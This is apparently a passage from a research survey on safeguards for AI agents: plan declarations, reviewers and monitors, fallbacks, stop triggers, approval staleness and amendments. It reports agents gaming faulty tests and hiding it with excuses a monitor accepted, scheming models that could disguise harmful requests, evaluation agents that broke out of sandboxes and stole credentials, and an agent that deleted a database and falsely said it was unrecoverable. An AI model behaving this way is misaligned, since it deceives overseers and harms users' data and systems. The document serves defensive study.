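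Other research supports both sides. In one of Zhong and colleagues' cases, an agent made its program follow a faulty test and said this was for "backward compatibility", and a monitoring model accepted the excuse. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening could change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge could inspect the evidence. It also found that suppressing this influence could remove helpful corrections. Bobadilla and colleagues cite a study in which a weaker model caught far more cheating when it could read a stronger model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions.

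Wang and colleagues' reviewer became stricter when it saw the stated intent, the opposite of what Anthropic feared. One likely explanation is that the reviewer was instructed to refuse any mismatch between goal and command, and not to treat a genuine quotation as proof of permission. It therefore used the declaration mainly to check the command, whereas Anthropic was worried about free-form arguments for letting an action through.

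A declaration can contain both testable claims and an argument that the action is safe, and a reviewer could handle them differently. A harness can test object IDs, quotations and expected effects, so the reviewer should see them. The safety argument is harder to test. The harness could withhold it from the reviewer and save it for a later audit, where it could still help expose cheating without having influenced the approval. Alternatively, the reviewer could judge the command before reading the argument, then use the argument only to look for reasons to refuse. No study here tested either arrangement.

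The same question arises when the reviewer is a person. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) found that most of the drop in unsafe approvals came from giving reviewers the evidence. Summarizing that evidence as a likely consequence seemed to help further, though the estimate is uncertain. A confident but wrong summary could also mislead reviewers.

People may also pay more attention to a plan than to single actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must be about the plan's quality rather than its safety, but they suggest that people read plans. According to Claude Code's *permission modes* documentation, a user who approves a plan can leave the actions that follow to auto mode, so the plan may be the last thing the user reads before the work is finished.

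### Planners that try to mislead

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Bobadilla and colleagues tested an agent that was trying to deceive its reviewer. In the first study, the extra requests were harmless, and the planner had no reason to hide them. In the second, the agents cheated but mostly admitted it, and the harness did not act on their admissions. If it had blocked every admitted cheat, the agents might have started giving vaguer reasons, like those in the five runs where the cheating went unexposed.

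If the code is correct, even a dishonest planner can reach the tools only through a contract, and the log keeps that contract whether or not its goal is true. The log would help an investigator afterwards, but the small model might not recognize a false goal in time. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment on code generation in which a monitor had to separate attacks from honest work. It scored 0.52 when it saw only the plan and 0.96 when it saw the finished code, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also cite a more encouraging study, in which comments written by an untrusted model made a monitor's checks safer even when that model was deliberately attacking.

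Trębacz and colleagues warn that OpenAI's reviewer should not count as protection against a scheming model, because such a model could write a request that looks harmless. A declaration has the same weakness wherever the harness has no fact to check it against. If the snapshot agent were trying to destroy the month-end copies, it could list them among its twelve IDs and give their age as the reason, and the harness could not detect the real purpose.

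## What makes a fallback safe, and when must the agent take it?

A fallback is safe if the agent can still carry it out when the trigger fires and the user can accept the state it leaves behind. Most guidance on these conditions comes from older engineering work. Recent experiments with AI agents have mainly measured whether the agents stop at all.

### Five kinds of fallback

| Kind | Example | What it depends on |
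|---|---|---|
| Stop and report | The agent changes nothing more and tells the user that the sixth snapshot is in use. | A half-finished state that does no harm |
| Hand over to a person | The agent gives the database administrator the job and a list of what it has moved. | Someone with the time, knowledge and access to take over |
| Undo | The agent puts five snapshots back. | Intact copies, and room for them |
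| Compensate | An agent that sent a customer the wrong invoice sends a correction and a refund. | A remedy that the customer will accept |
| Switch to a simpler method | A fixed script that the administrator wrote takes over from the agent. | A script that somebody has tested on this kind of case |

A declaration can combine several of these. In the snapshot task, the agent undoes its moves and reports, and it involves the administrator only if it can't move a snapshot back.

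Software can make undoing easier by saving the earlier state automatically. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* describes a feature from the security company Rubrik, released in August 2025, that can reverse an agent's changes to files, databases, settings and code. A Rubrik manager warned that bank transfers and actions outside a customer's systems are harder to reverse. In the same article, Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends leaving critical steps to fixed scripts. These scripts can also write an "undo file" that records the original state or the exact reverse operation. For the snapshot task, this file would list where each snapshot came from, so the harness could restore them without asking the agent what it had done.

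An agent can stop without ending the task. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes pauses whose next step depends on what is missing. An agent told to "give Sarah a bonus" would ask which Sarah, how much and why. An agent that can't confirm a fact would run one check and, if that didn't settle the matter, hand over to a person. An agent about to take a high-impact step that nobody has explicitly approved would explain the consequences and ask for approval. Without the limit of one check, an agent could keep looking until it found a result that let it continue.

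### When stopping does harm

Stopping is safe only if the current state can last until someone deals with it. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents know when not to act. In one task, seven models cancelled a user's flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. By then, stopping left the user with no flight. If the models had checked the rebooking instructions first, they could have stopped without harm.

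Stopping can do harm even when the agent has changed nothing. In the snapshot task, if the disk will be full by 3 a.m. and the agent sends its report at midnight to a user who is asleep, the database may stop accepting new data before anyone reads the report. In that case, the fallback should alert an on-duty administrator or run a tested script that adds temporary storage.

An agent may also stop without saying so clearly. In 17.8% of the runs in which an agent should have declined, it took no harmful action but didn't clearly refuse or ask a question. In another 2.6%, it took the harmful action and then claimed it had not. The harness should therefore send its own list of completed changes along with the agent's report.

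### Designs from databases, aircraft and cars

Database researchers faced the problem of half-finished work long before AI agents existed. A database normally treats a transaction as all or nothing and may lock the data involved until the transaction ends, so a transaction that takes hours can keep other users waiting. In *Sagas* (1987), Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting a long job, which they called a saga, into smaller transactions T1, T2, …, Tn, paired with compensating transactions C1, C2 and so on that reverse their effects. If the job fails after step j, the system runs the compensations in reverse order. The result is either T1, …, Tn or T1, …, Tj, Cj, …, C1.

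A compensation does not necessarily restore the exact earlier state. If T1 reserves an airline seat, C1 has to subtract one from the current number of reservations, because writing back the old number would erase any bookings other customers have made since then. An agent that reversed its work by restoring an old copy of a whole folder could erase other people's changes in the same way.

Compensations can fail too, and then a person may have to step in. Some steps, such as sending an email, can't be fully compensated, so it is best to put them after everything else that could fail. The snapshot task follows this order. The agent first moves the snapshots and tests the database, and permanent deletion comes seven days later.

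Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes a model for switching to a simpler method, called the Simplex architecture. It pairs a complex controller, which performs well but is hard to verify, with a simple one that engineers understand thoroughly. A monitor lets the complex controller run only while the simple one could still bring the system back to safety. Sha's examples include the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller was based on the one in the older 747. An agent's trigger should likewise fire while the fallback is still possible, instead of waiting for the main plan to fail.

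This design needs a second method that works. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) points out that a system can rely less on a language model only if it can rely more on something else. A robot can have a fallback controller, but many office tasks have no simple, trusted method, and the nearest equivalent is a person.

Fail-safe motion planning, which Silvia Magdici and Matthias Althoff proposed for self-driving vehicles in 2016, requires a fallback at every step. The vehicle plans its route around what other road users will probably do. It also calculates an emergency manoeuvre that avoids a collision even if they do something unlikely, within stated limits on how they can move. It continues along the next stretch of the route only if it has verified a safe manoeuvre from the end of that stretch. Otherwise it carries out the emergency manoeuvre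 it already has. As long as the assumptions hold, the vehicle always has a safe way to stop.

A harness could follow the same rule in the snapshot task. Before each move, it would check that the original disk had enough room for the agent to put back every snapshot, including the one about to be moved. New data may fill that disk while the agent works, so if the spare room became too small, the harness would make the agent start restoring while everything still fitted.

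### How long recovery stays possible

Some mistakes come to light only after the agent has finished. Let W be the recovery window, the time between a change and the moment when nobody can reverse it any longer. Let D be the delay before someone detects the mistake and R the time that recovery takes. The fallback works only if

D + R < W.

In the snapshot task, the storage system keeps the moved snapshots for 7 days, so W is 168 hours. Suppose someone notices a mistake after 24 hours, and it takes another 6 to reach the administrator, copy the snapshots back and check them. The data would be restored after 30 hours, with 138 to spare. If the agent deleted the snapshots immediately, W would be zero. The agent could still stop and report the loss, but no fallback could restore the data, so only checks made before the deletion could protect it.

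The condition also determines how often someone has to check. If recovery takes 6 hours, they must notice the mistake within 162 hours. A weekly check isn't frequent enough, because a mistake made just after one check could go unnoticed for 168 hours. Waiting for complaints may be even worse. If the finance team opens its month-end copies once a year, months could pass before anyone misses them, so someone would have to show the team the list of moved snapshots within those 162 hours.

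Estimates of D should be pessimistic. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents extracted credentials from Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and OpenAI's own security alert came eight days later, on 19 July. Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July. After an eight-day delay, the snapshots would already have been gone.

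The window can also close before the seven-day limit. Suppose the database disk had 10 GB free before the agent started, and the database grows by 1 GB an hour. After 10 hours, the twelve snapshots no longer all fit in their original place. The window for putting everything back is then 10 hours instead of 168, so a delay of 24 hours is too long. The administrator could still save the data by extending the seven-day limit or finding another disk. An agent that knows how fast the database grows should mention this in its declaration.

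### When continuing is worth the risk

Suppose the agent meets an obstacle and might still succeed if it continues. Let p be the chance of success, G the gain from success, L the loss from failure and C the cost of taking the fallback. On average, continuing is worth pG − (1 − p)L, and the fallback is worth −C. Continuing is better if pG − (1 − p)L > −C, which rearranges to

p > (L − C) / (G + L).

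In an invented example, success gains 10, failure loses 200 and the fallback loses 1. Continuing is then better on average than the fallback only if the chance of success is above 199/210, or about 95%. At 90%, continuing has an average value of 9 − 20 = −11, compared with −1 for the fallback.

The threshold depends heavily on what failure and the fallback cost. If failure cost only 20, continuing would be better above about 63%. If the loss stayed at 200 but the fallback cost 50, the threshold would be about 71%. Making a fallback cheaper therefore makes it reasonable to stop sooner, which is a good reason to prepare one carefully. (A very cheap fallback can also become an excuse for giving up, a form of gaming discussed later.)

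This rule assumes a single, final choice. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) mentions more formal work that treats handing a problem to a person as a comparison of losses, like the one above, or as an optimal stopping problem, in which the agent updates its estimate as it learns more. If an agent can run one more harmless check and still stop afterwards, it usually should. The rule fits best when the next step would remove the fallback.

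It also requires a good estimate of p. If an agent thinks its chance of success is 97% when it is really 90%, it will expect an average gain of 3.7 from continuing, but the actual average will be a loss of 11. Samani and Atkeson suggest estimating a model's reliability from its record on similar tasks, but they warn that these estimates hold only for inputs like the ones tested.

### Why triggers should be observable and fixed beforehand

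The user or developer can apply the switching rule before the task starts and turn the result into triggers. If they decide that moving a snapshot that is in use has less than a 95% chance of going well, they make "another program has the snapshot open" a trigger. During the task, the harness only has to test whether the file is open. Nobody has to estimate p again, so the agent can't raise the estimate just because it is close to finishing.

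The AgentAbstain tests show why the agent shouldn't be the only one watching for triggers. Each of the 263 tasks has two versions that differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and refuse or ask a question in the other. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right for only 59.5% of the tasks. On average, the models were right 80.6% of the time when they should have acted and 59.1% when they should have stopped.

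Some reasons for stopping appeared only during the work, for example when a tool failed or two records disagreed. In 74% of the failures to stop on these tasks, a tool had already given the agent the decisive information. A harness that checked the same information could have halted the run. The models declined about as often on tasks that would change something as on tasks that only required a report. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so current ones may do better, but Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that skill at completing tasks was largely unrelated to skill at stopping.

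A program can't test for every good reason to stop. The models did worst when sources of evidence conflicted, and code might not recognize such a conflict either. The declared triggers should therefore be a minimum. The harness makes the agent stop when one fires, and the agent may also stop for a reason nobody foresaw.

Fixed triggers will also stop some legitimate work. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian base theirs on whether an operation's requirements are met, such as whether a field is missing, rather than on the model's confidence. In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven model families, their system blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions, and its usability score on authorized tasks ranged from 75% to 92%. They describe the balance between safety and usability as adjustable, so a developer could set stricter conditions for deleting data than for editing a draft.

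### Does permission to stop change what agents do?

Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested whether agents behave more safely when they may quit. They gave 12 models 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates tools such as bank accounts and smart locks. The users' requests were harmless but left out important details. Each model worked under three sets of instructions. One didn't mention quitting, another allowed the agent to quit at any time, and the third required it to quit if it could not rule out harm or lacked the information to act safely. Another model then scored each run's safety from 0 to 3.

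| Model | Safety, quitting not mentioned | Safety, permission to quit | Safety, told when to quit | Share of tasks quit when told when to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 1.46 | 2.22 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.27 | 1.87 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 1.75 | 2.11 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0% |

Across all 12 models, giving agents permission to quit raised the safety score by an average of 0.17, and telling them when to quit raised it by 0.40. In one example, a user wanted to send all their Bitcoin to an address saved in a note, but the note contained two addresses. With only permission to quit, the agent noticed the ambiguity but still sent the money to the first address. With instructions on when to quit, it stopped and asked. This supports writing down specific triggers for stopping instead of just allowing an agent to stop.

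Helpfulness, also scored from 0 to 3, fell by an average of only 0.03, but it fell by 0.31 for GPT-4o. It could fall further in ordinary use. Every scenario was designed to be risky, so the study doesn't show how often the agents would quit tasks they could have finished safely. The safety score covered only the risks of the agent's tool calls, so it would not directly count the harm to a traveller whose agent cancelled a flight and then quit.

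Zhong and colleagues tested whether letting agents ask for human help reduces cheating on programming tasks that can't be passed honestly. In the main experiment, the instructions told agents to stop if they found a faulty test, but the harness returned their failed attempts and prompted them to try again. The researchers then let agents end the run by submitting a short request for human help. On the version of the software tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The option slightly reduced performance on the original, solvable tasks.

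The instruction to stop was therefore much less effective before the agents had a way to end the run. A declared fallback would likewise be unusable in practice if the harness responded to "I am stopping" with another request to finish.

A later study with newer models found a similar pattern. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave eight models nine programming problems with faulty checking programs, which could reject a correct solution. The problems were solvable, so this was not an exact replication. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote expected answers into its program or edited the test files. Each arrangement had 360 runs:

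| What the agent had | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Neither addition | 23.6% |
| A tool for reporting faults | 15.0% |
| A written policy against cheating | 9.7% |
| Both | 5.3% |

With both additions, six of the eight models never cheated, and the share of problems solved didn't noticeably change. The two that did cheat were Gemini models. Gemini 3.5 Flash's cheating rate rose when it had only the tool or only the policy. The study used just nine problems, and cheating rates varied widely between them. The tool's instructions also said that reporting a fault was always better than gaming the tests, so part of the tool's effect may have come from that sentence.

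The agents had often noticed the faults without reporting them. Their visible reasoning or code comments mentioned a problem in 797 of 1,800 runs, but their submitted answers mentioned one in only 213. Gomez concludes that an exit has to be designed so that agents will use it.

The Hugging Face break-in shows what can happen when agents don't give up. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. OpenAI says the agents rarely gave up even when a task seemed impossible, and that some turned to increasingly risky methods. It now wants to train models with rewards for recognizing a broken task and stopping safely. A safe exit might have helped, but the agents were also trying to cheat and had already broken out of their sandboxes.

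None of these experiments tested a fallback that required the agent to repair its own changes, such as putting five snapshots back.

### Rehearsing the fallback

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a database without permission while working for Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business community SaaStr. (This appears to be the deletion during a code freeze that Ng and colleagues describe.) The agent told Lemkin that the database couldn't be restored, but saved checkpoints made it possible to reverse the deletion. A Replit spokesperson told IT Brew that the agent had made the claim up, and that the company had since made the agent search Replit's documentation to give users more accurate information.

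Lemkin had a working fallback, but the agent gave him false information about it. A user who believed the agent might have stopped trying to restore the data and missed a recovery window. Searching the documentation should make such mistakes less likely. But documentation describes how recovery normally works, so it can't show that a usable copy of a particular database exists today.

An agent can test a fallback by rehearsing it. Before moving all twelve snapshots, the agent could move one and put it back, and the harness could check that its contents were unchanged. The rehearsal would also measure the recovery time. If restoring one snapshot takes two minutes, restoring eleven would take 22, which exceeds the ten-minute limit in the agent's declaration. The agent would then need a longer limit or smaller batches.

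A fallback that worked in rehearsal can still fail later, since permissions and free space can change. Some fallbacks, such as persuading a stranger to return a payment, are hard to rehearse. For these, the user should assume that recovery may fail and rely more on checks before the action. The user should also have recovery instructions that don't come from the agent, because the agent may be wrong about what it can undo.

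### Fallbacks that fail with the main plan

A fallback is of little use if the fault that stops the main plan also disables the fallback. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main plan and the fallback each fail 5% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of runs. Suppose instead that half of the main plan's failures come from a fault that always disables the fallback too, and that the fallback fails in 5% of the main plan's other failures. Both then fail in 0.025 + 0.025 × 0.05 ≈ 2.6% of runs, about ten times as often.

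Using the same model to plan and to check the plan can create this problem. Samani and Atkeson discuss an experiment in which GPT-4 planned how to rearrange blocks and then judged whether plans were valid. It approved 38 of 45 invalid plans. GPT-4 is old, but newer models may also overlook their own mistakes. The agent that chose the snapshots therefore shouldn't be the only one to decide whether to restore them.

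The plan and its fallback can also depend on the same equipment. In the first version of the snapshot task, the holding folder could have been on the same disk as the database, where one disk failure would destroy both. Moving the snapshots to another disk removes that weakness, but the agent may still need the same password and network connection to put them back. It would be safer for the harness to restore them, using its own access and the undo file.

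A reviewer can look for shared faults by asking whether the fallback would still work after each trigger. It probably would for most of the snapshot agent's triggers, such as a file in use or a failed test query. But "a move fails" could mean that the connection between the two disks is down, and then the agent can't move anything back either. The declaration therefore also covers snapshots that can't be moved back. The agent leaves them where they are and alerts the administrator, who can repair the connection or extend the seven-day limit before the storage system deletes them.

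## When does a declaration go out of date, and how should it be changed?

An agent writes its declaration from what it knows at the time, but it may not start work until hours or days later. By then the declaration may be stale, meaning that facts it relied on have changed.

The facts behind a plan can change after the agent declares it, as when a program opens the sixth snapshot after the agent has listed it for deletion. The harness can usually check facts like this again. The reviewer's approval can also lapse, even if it was correct when given. A user who approved the list when no snapshot was under legal hold has not agreed to delete one that is under hold now.

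The user's wishes may change too, for example if the company has bought a larger disk and no longer wants anything deleted. The server holds no record of that, so the agent will find out only if it asks or the user tells it. The timer in OpenAI's Model Spec, which stops an agent until someone confirms a new scope, gives the user a regular chance to mention such a change. The fallback can also go out of date while the main plan still works. If new data fills the original disk, the agent can still move snapshots away but can't put them back, and a harness that rechecks only the main plan would miss this.

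### The gap between checking and acting

Security researchers use the term "time of check to time of use" for a common software weakness in which a program checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program acts as if it were still true. Agents are especially exposed because the model has to read each result and choose its next step, which leaves more time for the condition to change between the check and the action.

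Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for this weakness in AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. They removed the tasks about prompt injection and those that needed only one tool call, which left 66. In 56 of these, an early tool call read something that a later call assumed had not changed. The researchers labeled the tasks by hand and did not attack the agents, so the label means only that a badly timed change could cause an error.

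They then tested three defences with GPT-4o. In the first, a model rewrote the user's request to discourage plans that relied on old information, but this reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. The second, a monitor, checked for risky pairs of tool calls. It found 25% of the vulnerable cases in the benchmark's own solutions and 14% in the agent's plans, probably because it had information about what the tools did but not about what the user wanted. The third combined two tool calls into one, which cut the average gap between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

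With all three in place, the share of completed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. Most of the tasks were vulnerable, so it is unclear why the starting figure was only 12%. It may include only the cases the monitor flagged.

Fusing calls prevents the model from reading the first result before the second call runs, so it suits decisions that follow a fixed rule, such as "move this snapshot if it has no legal hold". A declaration's assumptions can supply such rules. But fusing doesn't address the longer wait between the agent's first look at the server and the user's approval.

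### How long an approval stays valid

*Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) measured how quickly approvals expire in five simulated systems that adjust themselves while running, including a network of connected devices, an online marketplace and a service that assigns jobs to servers. In each system, a fixed rule determined whether a proposed adjustment was acceptable. The device network's rule was that packet loss, the share of data lost on the way, must not exceed 0.10. The researchers recorded the systems running, then reapplied the rule to the same adjustment using the system's state several steps later.

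After eight steps, the verdict had changed in 5.3% of cases for the job service and 48.4% for the device network. Some verdicts had changed from unacceptable to acceptable. Of the approvals that were correct at first, 3.4% to 24.7% had become wrong by then, depending on the system.

An approval's age did not always predict whether it still held. In the device network, verdicts had changed almost as often after one step as after eight, so a shorter deadline would have helped little. In the marketplace, the share of changed verdicts rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight, so acting sooner would have helped.

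Shraga and colleagues instead estimate a separate lifetime for each approval:

lifetime in steps ≈ distance from the limit ÷ average recent change per step

Suppose packet loss is 0.06, which is 0.04 below the limit, and has recently moved by about 0.01 per step. The approval then lasts four steps. If packet loss had moved by only 0.004 per step, it would last ten. With this rule, the share of correct approvals that expired within eight steps fell to between 0% and 1.8%. In the device network, the simulator's average performance score stayed at −960 with this rule but fell to −1200 with a fixed deadline.

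The researchers compared these scores in only one system, and the approvals in the main test came from the fixed rule, not an AI reviewer. They also tested four AI reviewers on the device network, without the lifetime rule. Between 11.5% and 36.8% of the adjustments these reviewers approved were unacceptable eight steps later, but some may have been unacceptable from the start.

The formula works best for quantities that change gradually. The previous section's ten-hour limit on restoring snapshots to a filling disk follows the same logic. A legal hold is different because it can be imposed without warning, and a snapshot can't be close to being under hold.

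Shraga and colleagues also measure age from when the system observes the facts, not from when the reviewer approves the action. If the agent lists the snapshots on Monday, the user approves the list on Wednesday and the agent acts on Thursday, the facts are three days old even though the approval is only one day old.

### Twelve snapshots and a three-day-old approval

Suppose the user approves the snapshot declaration as soon as the agent has checked the facts, and the agent starts work three days later. Assume each snapshot has a 1% chance per day of coming under legal hold (an invented figure, and probably a high one). The chance that all twelve are still free of hold is 0.99^(12 × 3) = 0.99^36, or about 70%, so there is about a 30% chance that the approval covers at least one snapshot now under hold. That chance would be 11% after one day and 57% after seven.

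This assumes that holds arrive independently, but a single court case could cover several snapshots at once. If every hold covered all twelve, the chance after three days would be only 3%, but a hold would leave the agent with no snapshots it could delete.

The harness could guard against this in three ways:

| Check | If a snapshot has come under hold | If someone has only corrected a snapshot's description | What it can miss |
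|---|---|---|---|
| The approval expires after one day | Blocks the move | Blocks the move | A hold that arrives on the first day |
| Version check: has the snapshot's record changed since the approval? | Blocks the move, if the hold changes that record | Blocks the move | A hold listed only in a separate register |
| Recheck of the declared assumptions | Blocks the move | Allows the move | A change in a fact that nobody declared |

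The expiry is the simplest option, but it would also block the job in the 70% of cases where no hold has arrived. The version check could be even more disruptive. If each record has a 5% daily chance of a harmless correction, there is an 84% chance (1 − 0.95^36) that at least one of the twelve has changed after three days.

The recheck also has to happen just before the snapshots are deleted. The agent only moves them, and the storage system deletes them seven days later. With the same 1% daily risk, there is a 57% chance that at least one comes under legal hold during that week, after the agent has finished. The storage system should therefore check each snapshot against the register of legal holds at that point and keep any that are listed.

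### Which changes should block an action?

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares version checks with rechecks on 16 kinds of operation, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting someone access. It pairs harmful changes with harmless ones. In one pair, an agent is about to promote a validated data snapshot when either the snapshot fails a new validation or somebody updates an audit field. Both events raise the record's version number from 17 to 18, but only the first makes the promotion unsafe.

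The researchers ran these operations on a real database and made each change arrive at the worst moment, between the check and the action. Each method faced the same 3,520 scripted cases:

| Method | Unsafe actions, share of all cases | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Safely completed, share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Check first, then act in a separate step | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
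| Block if anything in the system has changed | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Block if this record's version has changed | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Block only if a declared condition fails | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

(The last column includes cases where another program had already produced the right result.)

Rechecking the conditions clearly did best, but partly because of how the researchers set up the test. They defined harmless changes as those that left the declared conditions true, so a check of those conditions was bound to allow those changes. They also chose the mix of harmful and harmless changes, and version checks would cause less disruption where harmless changes are rare.

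Checking in a separate step gave no protection here because every change arrived after the check. When up to 16 other programs made changes at random times, at most 0.2% of attempts with the same method ended in unsafe actions. A check just before acting may therefore be enough to guard against ordinary accidents. If an attacker can time a change, the check and the action need to be one operation.

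Zheng and colleagues tested five cases in which the danger lay outside the declared conditions, including an approval that expired after the agent had read it and a file that gained a new user just before it was deleted. The condition check allowed all five unsafe actions. The version check stopped three, but missed the two in which the relevant change was in another table. A harness could use both checks, stopping if a condition fails and looking again if a version change is unexplained.

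The example of the file's new user shows how to guard against changes to a fact stored elsewhere. Adding a check for new users to the conditions stopped the deletion if the new user was already on record, but not if the deletion overlapped with the recording of that user. Requiring both operations to lock the file's record first fixed this, and increased the typical time for a deletion from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds. A register of legal holds could work the same way, but the legal team's software would also have to use the lock.

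Safety also depends on whether the model or the harness keeps track of the version number. When the harness relied on the number the model wrote in its request, 4.9% of the decisions were unsafe. Phi-4-mini wrote a different number from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its requests, and sometimes the wrong number matched the new version. When the harness recorded the number itself, no unsafe actions got through.

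Agents often retried blocked actions, although every retry in this test was unsafe. They retried in 48.2% of cases when the harness reported only that the version had changed and gave them a possibly outdated copy of the record. Giving them the current record reduced this to 26.6%, and the rate fell to 1.6% when the harness also named the failed condition and the value it had found. These were small open models, and stronger ones may retry less often. Still, naming the failed assumption takes little extra work and gives the agent the information it needs to propose a change.

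### When should an agent reconsider its plan?

A check can detect that something has changed, but the agent must still decide whether to rethink its plan. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) starts from the fact that thinking takes time and the world can change in the meantime. A plan saves time because the agent can ignore options that conflict with it. But the agent made the plan with incomplete information, so it must sometimes be willing to change the plan.

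Bratman and colleagues' design has a filter that discards options that conflict with the agent's plan, and an override that lets some of them through for consideration. They call an agent cautious when it stops to consider a conflicting option, and bold when it carries on. In one example, a robot called Rosie arrives to replace the picture tube in a faulty computer terminal and finds that somebody has turned the contrast off, so reconsidering saves a tube. In another, Rosie finds that the old tube can be repaired and that this would be slightly better than replacing it, but the improvement is worth less than the time spent deciding. They argue that no override can get every case right, because making the agent less likely to waste time also makes it more likely to miss something useful.

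A declaration's triggers resemble the override because both are quick tests chosen in advance. But Rosie can adopt a better option without asking anyone, whereas an agent bound by its declaration can only take the fallback or propose an amendment.

Kinny and Georgeff's *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991) compared bold and cautious agents in a simplified version of Tileworld, a grid on which an agent earns points by filling holes while new ones appear. The cautious agent reconsidered its plan at every step, the bold one only after finishing its plan, and a third at fixed intervals. According to Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, the bold agent did better when the grid changed slowly, because it didn't waste time reconsidering. The cautious agent did best when the grid changed very fast.

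Cariani objects that whether to reconsider should depend on what has changed, not just on how much time has passed. He proposes that an agent reconsider when a conflicting option looks good enough on some feature the agent can check with almost no effort. He also distinguishes reconsidering a plan from revising it, since an agent can reconsider and still keep its plan. For the snapshot agent, a harmless correction to a description could justify a brief pause without requiring any amendment.

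The Tileworld results are about efficiency, and nothing on the grid is as hard to reverse as deleting data. Legal holds may be rare enough that a bold agent would usually finish sooner, but the harm from destroying one snapshot that a court has asked for could outweigh all the time saved.

*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) classifies agents by when they drop an intention. A blindly committed agent keeps its intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also drops its intention if it no longer believes success is possible. An open-minded agent drops its intention if it believes it has succeeded or if the intended result is no longer one of its goals.

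None of these rules is enough for the snapshot task. If a snapshot comes under legal hold, the agent can still delete it and may still have the goal of freeing 200 GB. Even an open-minded agent could therefore delete it, unless its goals also included respecting legal holds. A declaration needs a further rule to stop when an assumption fails, even if success is still possible and the user still wants it. All three types of commitment also depend on the agent's beliefs, so a blindly committed agent would stop too early if it wrongly believed it had freed the space. This is another reason for the harness to measure the result itself.

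### How to amend a declaration

Suppose the agent checks the register on Thursday, before moving anything, and finds that snapshot 4 is now under legal hold. A trigger has fired, so it can't continue under the existing declaration. It could amend the declaration as follows:

1. Pause. The harness blocks every tool call that would change something, except those in the fallback. If the agent had already moved some snapshots, it would put them back before proposing an amendment.
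2. Record what changed. The agent writes that snapshot 4 came under hold after the approval, and the harness attaches the entry from the register. The agent also rechecks the other assumptions, which are just as old.
3. Restate the primary outcome and the fallback. The twelve snapshots take up 214 GB. If snapshot 4 accounts for 10 GB of that, the other eleven still free 204 GB and the outcome can stay the same. If it accounts for 20 GB, they free only 194 GB, so the agent must propose either a lower target or another snapshot.
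4. Obtain fresh approval if the scope grows. Removing snapshot 4 only makes the scope smaller, which the harness can confirm by comparing the two lists. Adding a thirteenth snapshot or a new kind of action requires the user's approval. So should a lower target, a later expiry or a weaker fallback, because the user agreed to the job on the original terms.
5. Keep the old version. The harness stores both declarations with their times, and records which one was in force for each tool call.

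Putting snapshots back before every amendment can waste work, especially if the agent then moves most of them again. The original declaration could instead allow the agent to leave a half-finished job in place for, say, an hour while the user decides. This is reasonable only if the half-finished state is safe for that long and the fallback would still work afterwards. If the hour passes without an answer, the harness starts the fallback.

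An amendment must come before the action it covers. If the agent moves a thirteenth snapshot and then adds it to the list, the move is still a deviation. Keeping the old version also helps reveal an agent that uses amendments to change its target, a form of gaming covered in the next section.

None of these studies tested the whole procedure. Zheng and colleagues' results support checking conditions at the time of the action and telling the agent what failed, but they don't show how often users would approve a bad amendment.

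### Is amending better than stopping?

The simplest alternative is to end the task whenever a trigger fires and make the user start again. The agent then can't argue for a larger scope, and the user has no amendment to review. But in the example with a three-day-old approval, this would end 30% of jobs, usually because of a single snapshot, even though the agent could safely have moved the other eleven.

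Let S be the cost of starting again, r the cost of reviewing an amendment, q the chance that the reviewer approves a harmful one, and H the harm it would do. Amending is better on average if

r + qH < S.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that starting again takes an hour of the user's time, reviewing an amendment takes five minutes, and 2% of amendments are harmful but the reviewer approves them. Amending saves 55 minutes, so it is better if the average harm from one of those amendments is equivalent to less than 55 ÷ 0.02 = 2,750 minutes of work, or about 46 hours. Restoring a few snapshots from the recoverable area would take far less time than that, but losing evidence in a court case could do far more harm. A sensible policy would therefore allow amendments to the list of snapshots to move, but not to the rule that the storage system must check for legal holds before it deletes anything.

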